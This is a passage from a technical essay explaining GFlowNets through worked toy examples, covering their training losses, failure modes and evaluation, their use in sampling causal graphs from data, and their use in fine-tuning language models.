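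Now imagine water running through pipes that connect the states. It drains from each finished string at a rate equal to the reward, so 8 litres a minute must enter at the empty string. Both 00 and 01 lie downstream of a first bit of 0, so that pipe carries 1 + 1 = 2 litres. The pipe for a first bit of 1 carries 2 + 4 = 6. The forward policy, P_F, gives each action a probability equal to its share of the water leaving the current state:

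P_F(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s)

| Choice | Flow | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First bit 0 | 2 of 8 | 1/4 |
| First bit 1 | 6 of 8 | 3/4 |
| After 0, append 0 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| After 0, append 1 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| After 1, append 0 | 2 of 6 | 1/3 |
| After 1, append 1 | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |

The builder reaches 11 with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as it should. It produces 10 with probability 1/4, and 00 and 01 with probability 1/8 each.

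We found these flows by adding up every reward, which is impossible for large sets of molecules, causal graphs or sentences. A GFlowNet instead estimates the flows with a neural network, and training corrects the estimates wherever they are inconsistent with one another.

### Balance conditions and the training loss

The original training method relies on flow matching, the condition that the water entering a state equals the water leaving it:

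Σ F(s → s′) over all parents s = Σ F(s′ → s″) over all children s″

For a finished object, the right-hand side is R(x). Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved that if the condition holds at every state, the forward policy draws each object with probability R(x)/Z. Z doesn't need to be known in advance, because it equals the total flow out of the starting state. The training loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of inflow and outflow. Without the logarithms, the very large flows near the start would dominate the loss, and the tiny flows near the end would barely affect it.

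Yoshua Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, set out a condition on single steps, called detailed balance. It needs a backward policy, P_B(s | s′), which is the share of the water entering s′ that comes from s:

F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

For the step from the empty string to 1, this becomes 8 × 3/4 = 6 × 1. The backward probability is 1 because a string built from left to right has only one possible predecessor.

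Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, joined these steps together. If we multiply the detailed-balance equations along a whole trajectory, every intermediate flow appears once on each side and cancels. What remains is trajectory balance:

Z × ∏ P_F(s_t | s_{t−1}) = R(x) × ∏ P_B(s_{t−1} | s_t)

The loss for a trajectory τ is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

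L(τ) = [ log Z_θ + Σ log P_F(s_t | s_{t−1}) − log R(x) − Σ log P_B(s_{t−1} | s_t) ]²

Z_θ is a single adjustable number, the running estimate of Z. The sum of log P_F terms is the log-probability that the builder takes this trajectory. R(x) is the only term that carries information about the objects, and the log P_B terms divide that reward among the trajectories that lead to x. The bracket is positive if the builder takes the trajectory too often for its reward and negative if it takes it too rarely.

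Suppose an untrained network chooses every bit with equal probability and Z_θ is 8. It produces 11 with probability 1/4, so the left-hand side of the balance is 8 × 1/4 = 2, while the reward is 4. The bracket is log(2/4) = −0.69 and the loss is 0.48. For 00 and 01 the bracket is +0.69, which gives the same loss. For 10 it is zero, because the uniform policy already produces 10 with the right probability. Training makes both steps towards 11 more likely, and 00 and 01 less likely, until all four losses vanish. A zero loss on one trajectory does not show that the policy samples in proportion to the reward. If Z_θ were 16, the uniform policy would have no loss on 11 but a loss of 1.92 on 00.

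In each training step, the program draws a trajectory, scores the finished object, computes the loss and adjusts the network slightly. The trajectories do not have to come from the current policy. If their source can produce every trajectory and the loss reaches zero on all of them, the sampler draws objects exactly in proportion to their reward.

### Objects with more than one path

The backward policy matters when the builder can reach the same object in several ways, which the two-bit strings don't show. Suppose the builder fills bags with two balls each. A bag with one red and one blue ball has a reward of 1, as does a bag with two green balls, and every other bag has a reward of 0. The two rewarded bags should therefore each appear half the time. The builder can fill the mixed bag in two orders, red then blue or blue then red, but can fill the green bag in only one.

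If we gave each path a probability proportional to the reward at its end, the three paths would be equally likely. The mixed bag would appear 2/3 of the time and the green bag 1/3. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues showed that, in general, an object x reachable by n(x) paths would appear in proportion to n(x)R(x). Large molecules have exponentially more paths than small ones, so such a sampler would produce them far too often.

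The backward policy removes the bias. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to removing each ball from the mixed bag. Each path to that bag then has a target of 1 × 1/2, and the single path to the green bag has a target of 1 × 1. Dividing by Z = 2 gives path probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so each bag appears half the time. In general, adding up the trajectory-balance equation over every path to x gives Z × P(x) = R(x), because the backward probabilities of those paths sum to 1.

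This argument works for any backward policy. Whitammer and colleagues note that each backward policy has exactly one matching forward policy. They add that one can fix the backward policy, typically by making all predecessors equally likely, or train it along with the rest. On a 64 by 64 grid, training both policies was much faster because the network could converge to whichever of the many correct solutions was easiest to reach.

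### Reward maximisation and Markov chains

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise its expected reward. In the two-bit case, the best policy always outputs 11, for an average reward of 4, while a correct GFlowNet averages 2.75. The GFlowNet is therefore the worse choice for someone who wants the best string. But a program that always returns the highest-scoring hypothesis can't provide a posterior, because it leaves out the other plausible hypotheses, which was also the engineer's mistake in forecasting from the loose mount alone.

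A user can move between the two aims by raising the reward to a power, which is the same operation as cooling a posterior. With R⁴, the rewards become 1, 1, 16 and 256, and 11 appears 93% of the time.

In the 2021 molecule experiments, Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues compared a GFlowNet with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with MARS, a Markov chain method designed for molecules. Another neural network supplied the rewards by predicting how tightly each molecule would bind to a protein. That network's dataset of 300,000 molecules contained 233 with scores above 8. The GFlowNet's best run found 2,339 such molecules, of which 39 were in the dataset. Its thousand best molecules were also more varied, with an average similarity of 0.44 on a standard chemical measure, compared with 0.62 for PPO and 0.59 for MARS.

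Markov chains have trouble crossing regions of low reward. The same researchers compared the two methods on a four-dimensional grid with a peak near each of its 16 corners and almost no reward in between. With a background reward of 0.001, a chain on the plateau around a peak, where the reward is about 0.5, accepts a step into the low-reward region about once in 500 tries. As the background reward fell, the chain took far longer to visit every peak, while the GFlowNet was only slightly slower. A trained GFlowNet builds each sample from scratch, so consecutive samples can come from different corners. Its disadvantage is that drawing more samples does not correct the errors left by poor training, whereas a Markov chain that runs long enough will eventually reach the right distribution.

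### The link to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

The contrast with reinforcement learning is smaller than it first appears. Some versions of reinforcement learning add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. In 2024 Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues proved that training a GFlowNet with a fixed backward policy is equivalent to a problem of this kind. Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, restate the result and build on it. The program receives log P_B for each step and log R(x) at the end, plus an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly one. Its objective is therefore the average, over its own trajectories, of

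log R(x) + Σ log P_B − Σ log P_F

This equals log Z minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectories the builder takes and those a correct sampler would take, so only a correct sampler reaches the maximum, log Z. In the two-bit case, always choosing 11 scores log 4, or 1.39. The uniform policy scores 1.91, and the correct policy scores log 8, or 2.08. In the bag example, the P_B term subtracts log 2 from the score of each path to the mixed bag, which exactly offsets the advantage of having two paths.

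When the reward is prior times likelihood and each hypothesis has a single path, this objective is the evidence lower bound from variational inference. It also penalises omissions only mildly. A policy that never produces 11 but samples the other three strings in the correct proportions scores 1.39, only 0.69 below the maximum, even though 11 has half the target probability.

The equivalence lets researchers train GFlowNets with mainstream reinforcement learning tools. PPO is attractive because developers already use it at large scale to train language models. It collects a batch of trajectories, updates the policy several times on that batch, and limits how much each update can gain from moving away from the policy that produced the data. According to Zykova-Myzina and colleagues, PPO did badly in 2021 because the experiments omitted the log P_B rewards and the required entropy term, so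 the best policy was to find the single highest reward. Their version, Ent-PPO, includes both, plus a fixed-weight divergence term that corrects the entropy as the policy changes between updates.

Ent-PPO matched or beat the standard GFlowNet losses on three problems with between 65,536 and 161,051 possible objects, small enough to calculate the exact sampling error. Without the divergence term, and with 16 or 32 updates per batch, the error levelled off at a higher value. On a larger molecule problem, trajectory balance did as well as Ent-PPO when judged by its own samples, but a test on known molecules suggested that trajectory balance had missed parts of the distribution. This may be partly because trajectory balance has to estimate Z and trains inefficiently until that estimate is good, whereas PPO needs only the average return of its current policy.

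### Regions that training never visits

Suppose a GFlowNet for the two-bit strings starts with a strong bias against 11. It could settle on Z_θ = 4 and produce 00, 01 and 10 with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Those three trajectories would have zero loss. If the network still gives 11 a probability of one in a million, the loss on that trajectory is 191, but the network almost never samples it, so the average loss is about 0.0002. A developer watching that average would conclude that training had succeeded. If the trajectories came from a uniform policy instead, the average loss would be 48.

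*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence precise by bounding the sampling error by the square root of the average loss multiplied by a coverage factor. The factor is large if training rarely visits the trajectories that the forward and backward policies disagree about. For the biased sampler, it is 500,000. The bound then allows a divergence (summed over both directions) of up to 9.8, so the tiny loss guarantees almost nothing about the sampler's accuracy. The true divergence is 6.9. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* gives a related proof that minimising the trajectory-balance loss brings the sampler closer to its target.

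Zykova-Myzina and colleagues ran into this kind of failure with the Ising model, a standard test from physics. The model is a 16 by 16 grid of spins, each pointing up or down, and a configuration has a higher reward when more neighbouring spins agree. At low temperature, almost all the probability lies in two equally likely groups of configurations, one with nearly all spins up and one with nearly all spins down. The table shows results at the lower of two temperatures. Subtrajectory balance applies the balance condition to parts of a trajectory, and Metropolis–Hastings is the basic Markov chain method.

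| Method | Lower bound on log Z | Upper bound on log Z | Correlation error | Magnetisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance | 309.53 | 525.82 | 0.949 | 0.980 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 309.53 | 537.09 | 0.949 | 0.980 |
| Trajectory balance | 310.47 | 310.51 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Ent-PPO, two updates per batch | 310.47 | 310.50 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | – | – | 0.220 | 0.090 |

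A magnetisation error of 0.98 means that nearly every spin pointed the same way in nearly every sample, so detailed balance had found only one of the two groups. The lower bound for detailed balance, which uses the sampler's own output, is less than one unit worse than for trajectory balance, but the upper bound, which uses samples from the true distribution, is more than 200 units worse. The Metropolis–Hastings figures come from another study with a different training budget, so they are weak evidence about which method is more efficient. The reference samples came from Swendsen–Wang, a more specialised Markov chain method, and most problems have no such reference.

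Developers try to avoid blind spots by adding randomness during training. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues chose a random action 5% of the time. This works if a neglected region is only a step or two away. If reaching it takes twenty yes-or-no choices that the policy almost never makes, the builder will get there about once in 10^32 attempts. Random actions can also waste effort on regions the GFlowNet has already learned. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates a GFlowNet that keeps sampling such a region and misrepresents other regions of high probability.

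A network may also infer the value of objects it has never visited. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, found that the functions GFlowNets learn have a structure that helps them generalise. In the grid task, for example, the peaks are symmetrical, so finding some of them is evidence about the rest. Such generalisation is less reassuring for a safety system, because the theory that predicts a disaster may have little in common with the theories the network has already tried.

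### Long trajectories and the order of construction

When a GFlowNet builds an object with an unexpectedly high reward, training has to determine which earlier choices led to it. Flow matching and detailed balance first correct the flow at the last step. The correction can move back another step only when the GFlowNet revisits the preceding state, so information from the end of a long trajectory is slow to reach the early steps. By contrast, trajectory balance updates all the steps at once.

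Whitammer and colleagues tested this on strings of 120 bits, with higher rewards for strings closer to any of 60 hidden targets. They varied the number of bits added at each step from 1 to 10, so a string took from 120 steps down to 12. Flow matching improved as the trajectories got shorter. Trajectory balance gave the best match between probability and reward at every length, but its training signal is noisy because a single error covers every choice in a long trajectory, including choices that didn't affect the result. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) proposed guiding the backward policy so that substructures shared by many good objects receive more of the credit.

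The order in which the builder adds the parts can matter even more. In *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets*, Gritsaev, Katasonov and colleagues (October 2026) used strings in which the first symbols are random and each later symbol is usually a checksum, a total calculated from some of the first ones. A builder that starts with the random symbols then only has to do simple sums, while one that starts with the totals has to choose them before it has the symbols they depend on. The researchers began with the easy order and made it progressively worse by swapping random symbols with totals.

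| Order of construction | Runs that converged | Average training iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Random symbols first, then totals | 10 of 10 | 8,575 |
| Three swaps | 7 of 10 | 43,750 |
| Five swaps | 3 of 10 | 82,225 |
| Seven swaps | 1 of 10 | 97,275 |
| One random order, kept throughout | 2 of 10 | 87,225 |
| Uniform backward policy | 0 of 10 | 100,000 |
| Order learned during training | 4 of 5 | 67,800 |

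The averages count each failed run as 100,000 iterations, which was the limit. All these samplers have the same target distribution, and a correct solution provably exists for each. The uniform backward policy, a common default, never converged, probably because the network had to learn the right probabilities for every possible order.

The learned order came from a training method that chooses position and symbol separately, starts with no preference among positions, and penalises backward policies that remain random. Without that penalty, only one run in five converged. The method also worked in all five runs on a version with graphs, where a fixed random order failed every time. On Sudoku it was no faster than an ordinary fixed-order GFlowNet, so it may not help with harder problems.

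The parts of a scientific hypothesis also depend on one another. For example, it is easier to judge how fast a crack will grow after deciding that there is a crack. A GFlowNet that has to learn to add the parts in every order may fail to approximate a posterior that it could have learned by adding them in a sensible order.

### Networks that cannot represent the right flow

Some errors remain however long a GFlowNet trains. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied GFlowNets that build graphs using graph neural networks, which describe each node by its connections. They started from graphs with eight nodes, each linked to three others, and let the GFlowNet add one of two possible links. The resulting graphs had rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. Because the network could not distinguish the two links, it gave each a probability of 1/2 instead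 of the correct 0.1 and 0.9. The average error per graph stayed at 0.4 throughout training. When the researchers also gave the network the graph that each link would produce, it learned the correct probabilities.

The theory of Hu and colleagues includes a term for the network's limits. No small change to the network's weights can reduce some parts of the imbalance, so those parts can be missing from the training signal. Under their assumptions, including good coverage, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many steps, and it cannot fall below a floor set by the network's limits.

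How much probability an error misplaces also depends on where it occurs. If the two-bit builder chooses a first bit of 1 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.75, it misplaces 25% of the total probability. The same error of 0.25 in the second bit, after a first bit of 0, misplaces only about 6%, because only a quarter of the flow passes through that state. Da Silva and colleagues therefore replaced the plain average in the detailed-balance loss with a weighted one. A step gets less weight the more finished objects can be reached from it, which keeps the early steps from dominating the loss. Training became faster on the two of four tasks where early steps had dominated, and its speed stayed about the same on the others.

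### Testing whether the distribution is right

Many papers judge a GFlowNet by the number of high-reward objects it finds or by their average reward. These are good measures of search, but they do not show whether the proportions are right. Shen and colleagues' accuracy metric divides the average reward of the samples by the average under the true distribution and caps the result at 100%. In the two-bit case, a program that always outputs 11 scores 100%, because its average reward is 4 and the correct average is 2.75.

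da Silva and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They trained two GFlowNet variants that receive extra reward signals during construction, and left out a constraint that these variants need for correct sampling. Both scored 100% on the accuracy metric, even though one can prove that they sample from the wrong distribution. An ordinary GFlowNet with trajectory balance, which sampled much more accurately, scored between 81% and 97%. The researchers suspect that some of the original experiments with these variants omitted the constraint too.

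This criticism also limits what the 2021 molecule results can show. Finding 2,339 high-scoring molecules shows that the search was effective, but not that it sampled molecules in the right proportions, which a posterior requires. Whitammer and colleagues came closer to testing this by measuring the correlation between log-reward and log-probability on molecules held back from training. But even a perfect correlation would not be conclusive, because a sampler that draws in proportion to R⁴ instead of R would also achieve one.

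Da Silva and colleagues propose an alternative called flow consistency in subgraphs. The tester picks a small random group of objects, calculates the sampler's probability for each, and rescales those probabilities to add up to one. The tester then rescales the objects' rewards in the same way, measures the difference between the two sets of numbers, and repeats this with many groups. Z cancels out in the rescaling, so the tester doesn't need to know it. If an object has too many paths to list, the tester can estimate its probability from a sample of paths drawn with the backward policy. On two tasks where the researchers could calculate the true error, the test's correlation with that error was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and the test was up to a thousand times faster.

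The test can still miss a neglected region. The sampler that almost never produces 11 shows no error on the pair 00 and 10, because its probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2 have the same ratio as the rewards of 1 and 2. Only a group that includes 11 exposes the error. With four strings, half of all pairs include it, but with 10^16 objects, almost no small group will contain a member of a small missing region. The proof that a score of zero means a correct sampler requires every group to have some chance of selection. In practice, da Silva and colleagues take the groups from trajectories generated by a fixed policy, so the test is weak in regions that policy rarely reaches.

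Someone can check directly whether the GFlowNet has missed a particular hypothesis, but only if they have already thought of that hypothesis. An engineer who suspected an electrical fault could compute its reward and the probability that the GFlowNet gives it, then compare both numbers with those for the loose mount. If the electrical fault's reward were half as large but its probability a million times smaller, she would know that the sampler had missed it.

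## Sampling causal models from data with GFlowNets

On a small enough problem, a computer can score every hypothesis and show which ones a GFlowNet has missed. Causal discovery, which tries to work out from data what influences what, offers such problems. Each hypothesis is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The usual methods allow only directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), in which no variable can influence itself, even indirectly.

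### Why several graphs fit the same data

Suppose the engineer records friction, heat and vibration in many machines. All three rise and fall together, but once she knows the heat, knowing the friction doesn't help her predict the vibration. Three causal graphs imply this pattern.

| Graph | What else changes if she cools the machine | What else changes if she oils it |
|---|---|---|
| Friction → heat → vibration | Vibration | Heat and vibration |
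| Vibration → heat → friction | Friction | Nothing |
| Friction ← heat → vibration | Friction and vibration | Nothing |

She can rule out friction → heat ← vibration, because under that graph friction and vibration would be unrelated until she took heat into account. The other three graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same pattern of dependence. If the relationships are linear with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, she can't tell these three apart by taking more readings, and the standard scores leave their posterior odds equal to their prior odds. But only two of the three imply that a cooling fan would reduce the vibration.

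*SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) measured how much the prior matters in such cases. Zinage generated 1,000 observations in which one variable caused another, then gave the method a correct or an incorrect prior about the direction. When the relationship was linear, the method put 83% of the posterior on the true direction with the correct prior, and 85% on the wrong direction with the incorrect one. When the relationship is non-linear, the data do contain evidence of direction. In that case, the method put 95% on the true direction with the correct prior, but with the incorrect one it put 86% on the variables not being connected at all.

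The number of possible graphs grows very quickly with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 graphs, five allow 29,281 and ten allow about 4.2 × 10^18. A computer that scored a million graphs a second would need more than 130,000 years to score all the graphs for ten variables.

### Building a graph one arrow at a time

In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet to sample graphs from the posterior. Their method, DAG-GFlowNet, starts with a graph that has all the variables and no arrows. At each step, a neural network takes the current graph as input and outputs a probability of stopping. If the program does not stop, it picks one arrow to add, using a separate set of probabilities from the same network.

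A mask first rules out adding arrows that are already present or that would complete a cycle. After friction → heat and heat → vibration, for example, it blocks vibration → friction. The program keeps a table of which variables can reach which others, so it can update the mask quickly without searching the graph for cycles. The mask guarantees that every sample is a DAG. One rival method, DiBS, only discourages cycles, and 1.5% of its samples in a later test contained one.

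The program can stop at any point because every partial graph is a complete hypothesis. With only heat and vibration, there are three graphs. Suppose the graph with no arrow has a reward of 1, and each of the two with an arrow has a reward of 3. A correct sampler stops immediately with probability 1/7 and adds each arrow with probability 3/7. After adding an arrow, it must stop because the opposite arrow would make a cycle.

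The reward of a graph G is its prior times its marginal likelihood:

R(G) = P(G) × P(D | G)

A graph shows which variables influence which, but not how strongly. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data given the graph, averaged over all possible strengths and weighted by their prior. Its logarithm is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and those with arrows into it. Adding an arrow from heat to vibration therefore changes only the term for vibration. Training uses a form of detailed balance that needs only this change, so each step takes little computation.

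Once the network is trained, the probability of an arrow is the share of sampled graphs that contain it. *Modeling GRNs with a Probabilistic Categorical Framework* (2025) proposes the same calculation for links between genes, using samples from several GFlowNets.

### Sampling the strengths too

Formulas for the marginal likelihood exist only for a few kinds of model, such as linear relationships with Gaussian noise. If heat had no effect on vibration below 80 degrees and a large effect above it, the engineer would need a more flexible model, and the average over all its settings would be intractable.

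Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, avoided that average by making the settings part of the hypothesis. Their method, JSP-GFN, builds a graph as before. When it stops adding arrows, the network gives a centre and a width for each parameter θ, and the program draws the parameters from those bell curves. The reward becomes

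R(G, θ) = P(G) × P(θ | G) × P(D | G, θ)

The last factor is easy to compute even when each relationship is itself a small neural network, because the program only has to check how well one fully specified model fits the data. The program can also estimate the log-reward from a random batch of observations, which the 2022 method could not. The bell curves are a weakness because each has a single peak, while the true posterior over a neural network's parameters has many.

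### Accuracy on small and simulated graphs

In 2022, Deleu and colleagues generated 20 random networks of five variables, drew 100 observations from each, and computed the exact posterior by scoring all 29,281 possible graphs. The GFlowNet's probabilities for individual arrows and for longer chains of influence correlated strongly with the exact ones.

The 2023 experiment repeated this test with the parameters included and with more competing methods. The table compares each method's arrow probabilities with the exact values, averaged over 20 datasets.

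| Method | Correlation with exact posterior | Typical error in an arrow's probability |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.998 | 0.018 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 0.819 | 0.215 |
| VBG (GFlowNet for graphs, variational for parameters) | 0.816 | 0.237 |
| DiBS (variational) | 0.737 | 0.312 |
| Bootstrap with greedy search | 0.635 | 0.263 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 0.067 | 0.357 |

This is the best evidence that a GFlowNet can learn a posterior over explanations. VBG also uses a GFlowNet and does much worse, so the result depends on how the GFlowNet is combined with the rest of the method. The near-zero correlation for Metropolis–Hastings probably means that its chain was run too briefly or moved poorly between graphs, since a working Markov chain should handle five variables. The test was also easier than real data in that the model was given the true noise level.

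With 20 variables, there are too many graphs to list, so researchers compare samples with the graph that generated the data or test predictions on new observations. The 2022 method was competitive with other methods over 25 simulated datasets. With 50 variables it was still competitive, but its results varied more, and the researchers suspected that the network had not fully learned its target. In the 2023 tests on 20 variables, JSP-GFN predicted new observations better than all the other methods tested when the relationships were linear. When the relationships were non-linear and the model had 2,220 parameters, it roughly matched the best of them. Its log-probabilities also rose in step with the log-rewards, as they should, but Deleu and colleagues could check this only for hypotheses that it had sampled.

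### Proteins and genes

Both methods were tested on a standard biological dataset, published by Karen Sachs and colleagues in 2005, which records the activity of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells. Biologists have a reference graph with 17 arrows, though it may be incomplete. The 2022 test used 853 observations from a single experimental condition. The distance in the table is the average number of arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to turn a sampled graph into the reference graph. The ranking score measures how well the arrow probabilities separate real arrows from absent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

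| Method | Arrows per graph | Distance from reference | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.3 | 22.9 | 0.541 |
| Bootstrap with greedy search | 11.1 | 23.1 | 0.548 |
| Bootstrap PC | 7.8 | 20.7 | 0.520 |
| DiBS | 12.6 | 23.3 | 0.518 |
| BCD Nets | 4.1 | 18.1 | 0.510 |
| Structure MCMC | 11.0 | 22.7 | 0.508 |
| Gadget (Markov chain) | 10.6 | 21.8 | 0.479 |

No method did well. An empty graph would have a distance of 17, lower than that of every method, and the ranking scores are close to chance. BCD Nets has the lowest distance of the methods mainly because its graphs have few arrows.

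The GFlowNet does look better as a sampler. It returned graphs from many equivalence classes, and often several graphs from the same class, as a posterior sampler should. BCD Nets returned only two distinct graphs in 1,000 samples. However, structure MCMC, a Markov chain that adds and removes arrows, found a class with a higher score than any the GFlowNet found.

Deleu and colleagues then used 5,400 observations from nine conditions, including six interventions in which a chemical altered a particular molecule. The GFlowNet's ranking score was 0.700, higher than the 0.665 for structure MCMC but well below the 0.816 that earlier researchers had obtained from the exact posterior. With 11 variables, dynamic programming can calculate the exact probability of each arrow without listing every graph, although it does not provide samples of whole graphs. The gap between 0.700 and 0.816 suggests substantial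 approximation error even on this small problem.

More data can make the approximation harder. With thousands of observations, adding or removing a single arrow can change a graph's score enormously, which makes the scores hard for the network to learn. Rescaling them would make training easier but would change the posterior. The 2023 method had a similar problem on 4,200 protein measurements. Its log-probabilities no longer rose in step with the log-rewards, but came much closer to doing so with the dataset cut to 100 observations.

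On predictions about interventions absent from the training data, JSP-GFN had a total log penalty about 4% higher than Metropolis–Hastings. On a larger problem, with 2,628 measurements of 61 genes, its penalty was only about a quarter of that of Metropolis–Hastings. Deleu and colleagues compared it with only two methods on the larger problem, both based on Markov chains. Good predictions also do not show that the sampler gives each graph the right probability.

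The biological results are also limited because cells contain feedback loops, which acyclic graphs can't represent. If a loop matters, the true hypothesis isn't among the graphs being sampled, and better sampling can't add it. The arrows describe statistical dependence, and reading them as causes requires further assumptions or data from interventions.

### Choosing the next experiment

A posterior over graphs can show which experiment would be most informative. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes a loop in which a program estimates the posterior, chooses an intervention, and updates the posterior with the result. One common criterion is the expected information gain:

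gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction under each graph)

H is entropy, here measured in bits. The first term is the total uncertainty about the result, the second is the part that would remain if we knew the graph, and the difference is the epistemic part.

Suppose the engineer gives each of her three graphs a probability of one third, and her measurements are precise. Cooling the machine gives a different result under each graph, so it would identify the right one, a gain of 1.58 bits of information. Oiling it changes the heat and vibration under the first graph but neither under the other two, so it would gain 0.92 bits. Further passive readings would gain nothing. An experiment whose result is as random as a coin toss under every graph would also gain nothing, even though the result is very uncertain.

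Interventions can be expensive or unethical, so *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) used the same criterion to choose questions for an expert. Each question is about two variables, and the expert says whether the first directly causes the second, the second directly causes the first, or there is no direct link. The program multiplies each sampled graph's weight by the probability that the expert, who may make mistakes, would give that answer if the graph were correct, so it doesn't have to retrain the sampler.

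On the protein data, starting from 500 graphs produced by a simpler statistical method, asking a simulated expert 40 questions brought the samples about 14 arrows closer to the reference graph. When Bonilla and colleagues started from a trained DAG-GFlowNet instead, the distance shrank further. These gains are less impressive than they seem because the expert's answers came from the same reference graph used for scoring, and 11 molecules form only 55 pairs. A test on 50 genes, which did not use a GFlowNet, was harder because it involved 1,225 pairs. By 100 questions, the information-gain rule was clearly ahead of the alternatives, including always asking about the most uncertain link.

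The choice of question depends on the sampled graphs. If all of them contain the same wrong arrow, they make almost the same prediction about the expert's answer, so the expected gain is close to zero and the program is unlikely to ask. A scientist who relied on the sampler would likewise have no reason to run the experiment that would reveal the error. Bonilla and colleagues' program occasionally makes small random changes to the graphs, which may restore a missing alternative if it is only an arrow or two away.

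### How far the method has scaled

The 61-gene network of 2023 appears to be the largest causal graph anyone has sampled with a GFlowNet. Later work has concentrated on making training more reliable. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) adds a second sampler that looks for regions where the first sampler's loss is high, and its tests include causal graphs. In *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets*, da Silva, Souza and Lahlou (2026) write that GFlowNets still often fail on "even simple multi-modal distributions" over fairly small sets. They divide the objects into groups, for instance by the number of construction steps, and train a component of the sampler for each group. For causal graphs, that would mean grouping by the number of arrows. Across their benchmarks, the mixture learned faster and found more of the high-reward regions with almost no extra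 computation.

Other methods handle more variables but solve a different problem. *CauScale* (2026) describes a neural network that was trained on simulated graphs with 500 variables and can process up to 1,000. Its tests measure how accurately the network recovers the arrows, so they don't show whether it can sample whole graphs in proportion to their posterior probability.

Zinage found that the difference matters when he tested his variational method. In a simulation with 20 variables, a version that treated arrows as independent predicted individual arrows almost as well as the full version. On ten-variable graphs, small enough to list every graph equivalent to the true one, the independent version gave none of those equivalent graphs any probability, and the full version reached only 6% of them on average. Zinage cites Scientist AI as a motivation. He tested his method on graphs of up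 to 50 variables but did not compare it with a GFlowNet.

Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that scaling these methods up "remains to be shown", and the later work on causal graphs has not shown it. The number of hypotheses is probably not the main obstacle. Sixty-one variables allow about 10^624 graphs, roughly the number of possible 133-word texts with a vocabulary of 50,000. But theories written in ordinary language, as in the 2026 version of Scientist AI, lack three advantages of the causal problems: a fixed list of variables, a simple formula for scoring each graph, and scores that usually need only a small recalculation after a small change.

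Each network in the 2022 and 2023 experiments also learned the posterior for only one dataset. It can produce new graphs quickly, but when the data change, the rewards change too, so researchers must train it further or reweight its old samples. A general predictor would have to handle new evidence with every question.

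## GFlowNet training for language models

Language models might remove two limits of the causal samplers. They can express a hypothesis in plain English instead of as arrows between a fixed list of variables, and one network can take any question as input, so it does not have to be trained from scratch for each dataset. But they generate text from left to right, and a good explanation has to fit what comes after it as well as what comes before.

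### Explaining an ending that is already known

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program can use these probabilities to continue a text one token at a time, or to score a finished text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose a maintenance report begins "The machine is vibrating" and ends "so the engineer replaced the shaft", and the sentence in between is missing. Call the opening X, the ending Y and the missing chain of reasoning C. The probability that the model gives to the ending is a sum over every possible chain:

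p(Y | X) = Σ p(C | X) × p(Y | X, C)

If only three chains were possible, the sum might look like this.

| Missing explanation | p(C given X) | p(Y given X and C) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mount is loose | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| The filter is clogged | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| The shaft is cracked | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.85 |

The cracked shaft explains the ending best, but a model given only the opening would generate it one time in ten. To do better while still writing from left to right, the model would need, before choosing the first token, the total probability of all the chains that start with each candidate token and lead to Y. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 chains of 20 tokens, too many to add up. A common shortcut is to put the ending in the prompt and ask for an explanation, but this doesn't ensure that explanations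 appear with their posterior probabilities.

### Sampling chains of reasoning

In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models of up to six billion parameters as GFlowNets. This training requires only a score, called the reward, for each finished chain of reasoning. For a chain C linking a question X to an answer Y, the reward is p(C | X) × p(Y | X, C), which the original model computes. A perfect sampler would therefore draw chains from the posterior p(C | X, Y).

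Like the two-bit strings, each text has only one construction path. Xue, Song and colleagues point out in *Flow of Spans* (2026) that training then reduces to soft Q-learning, a form of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning.

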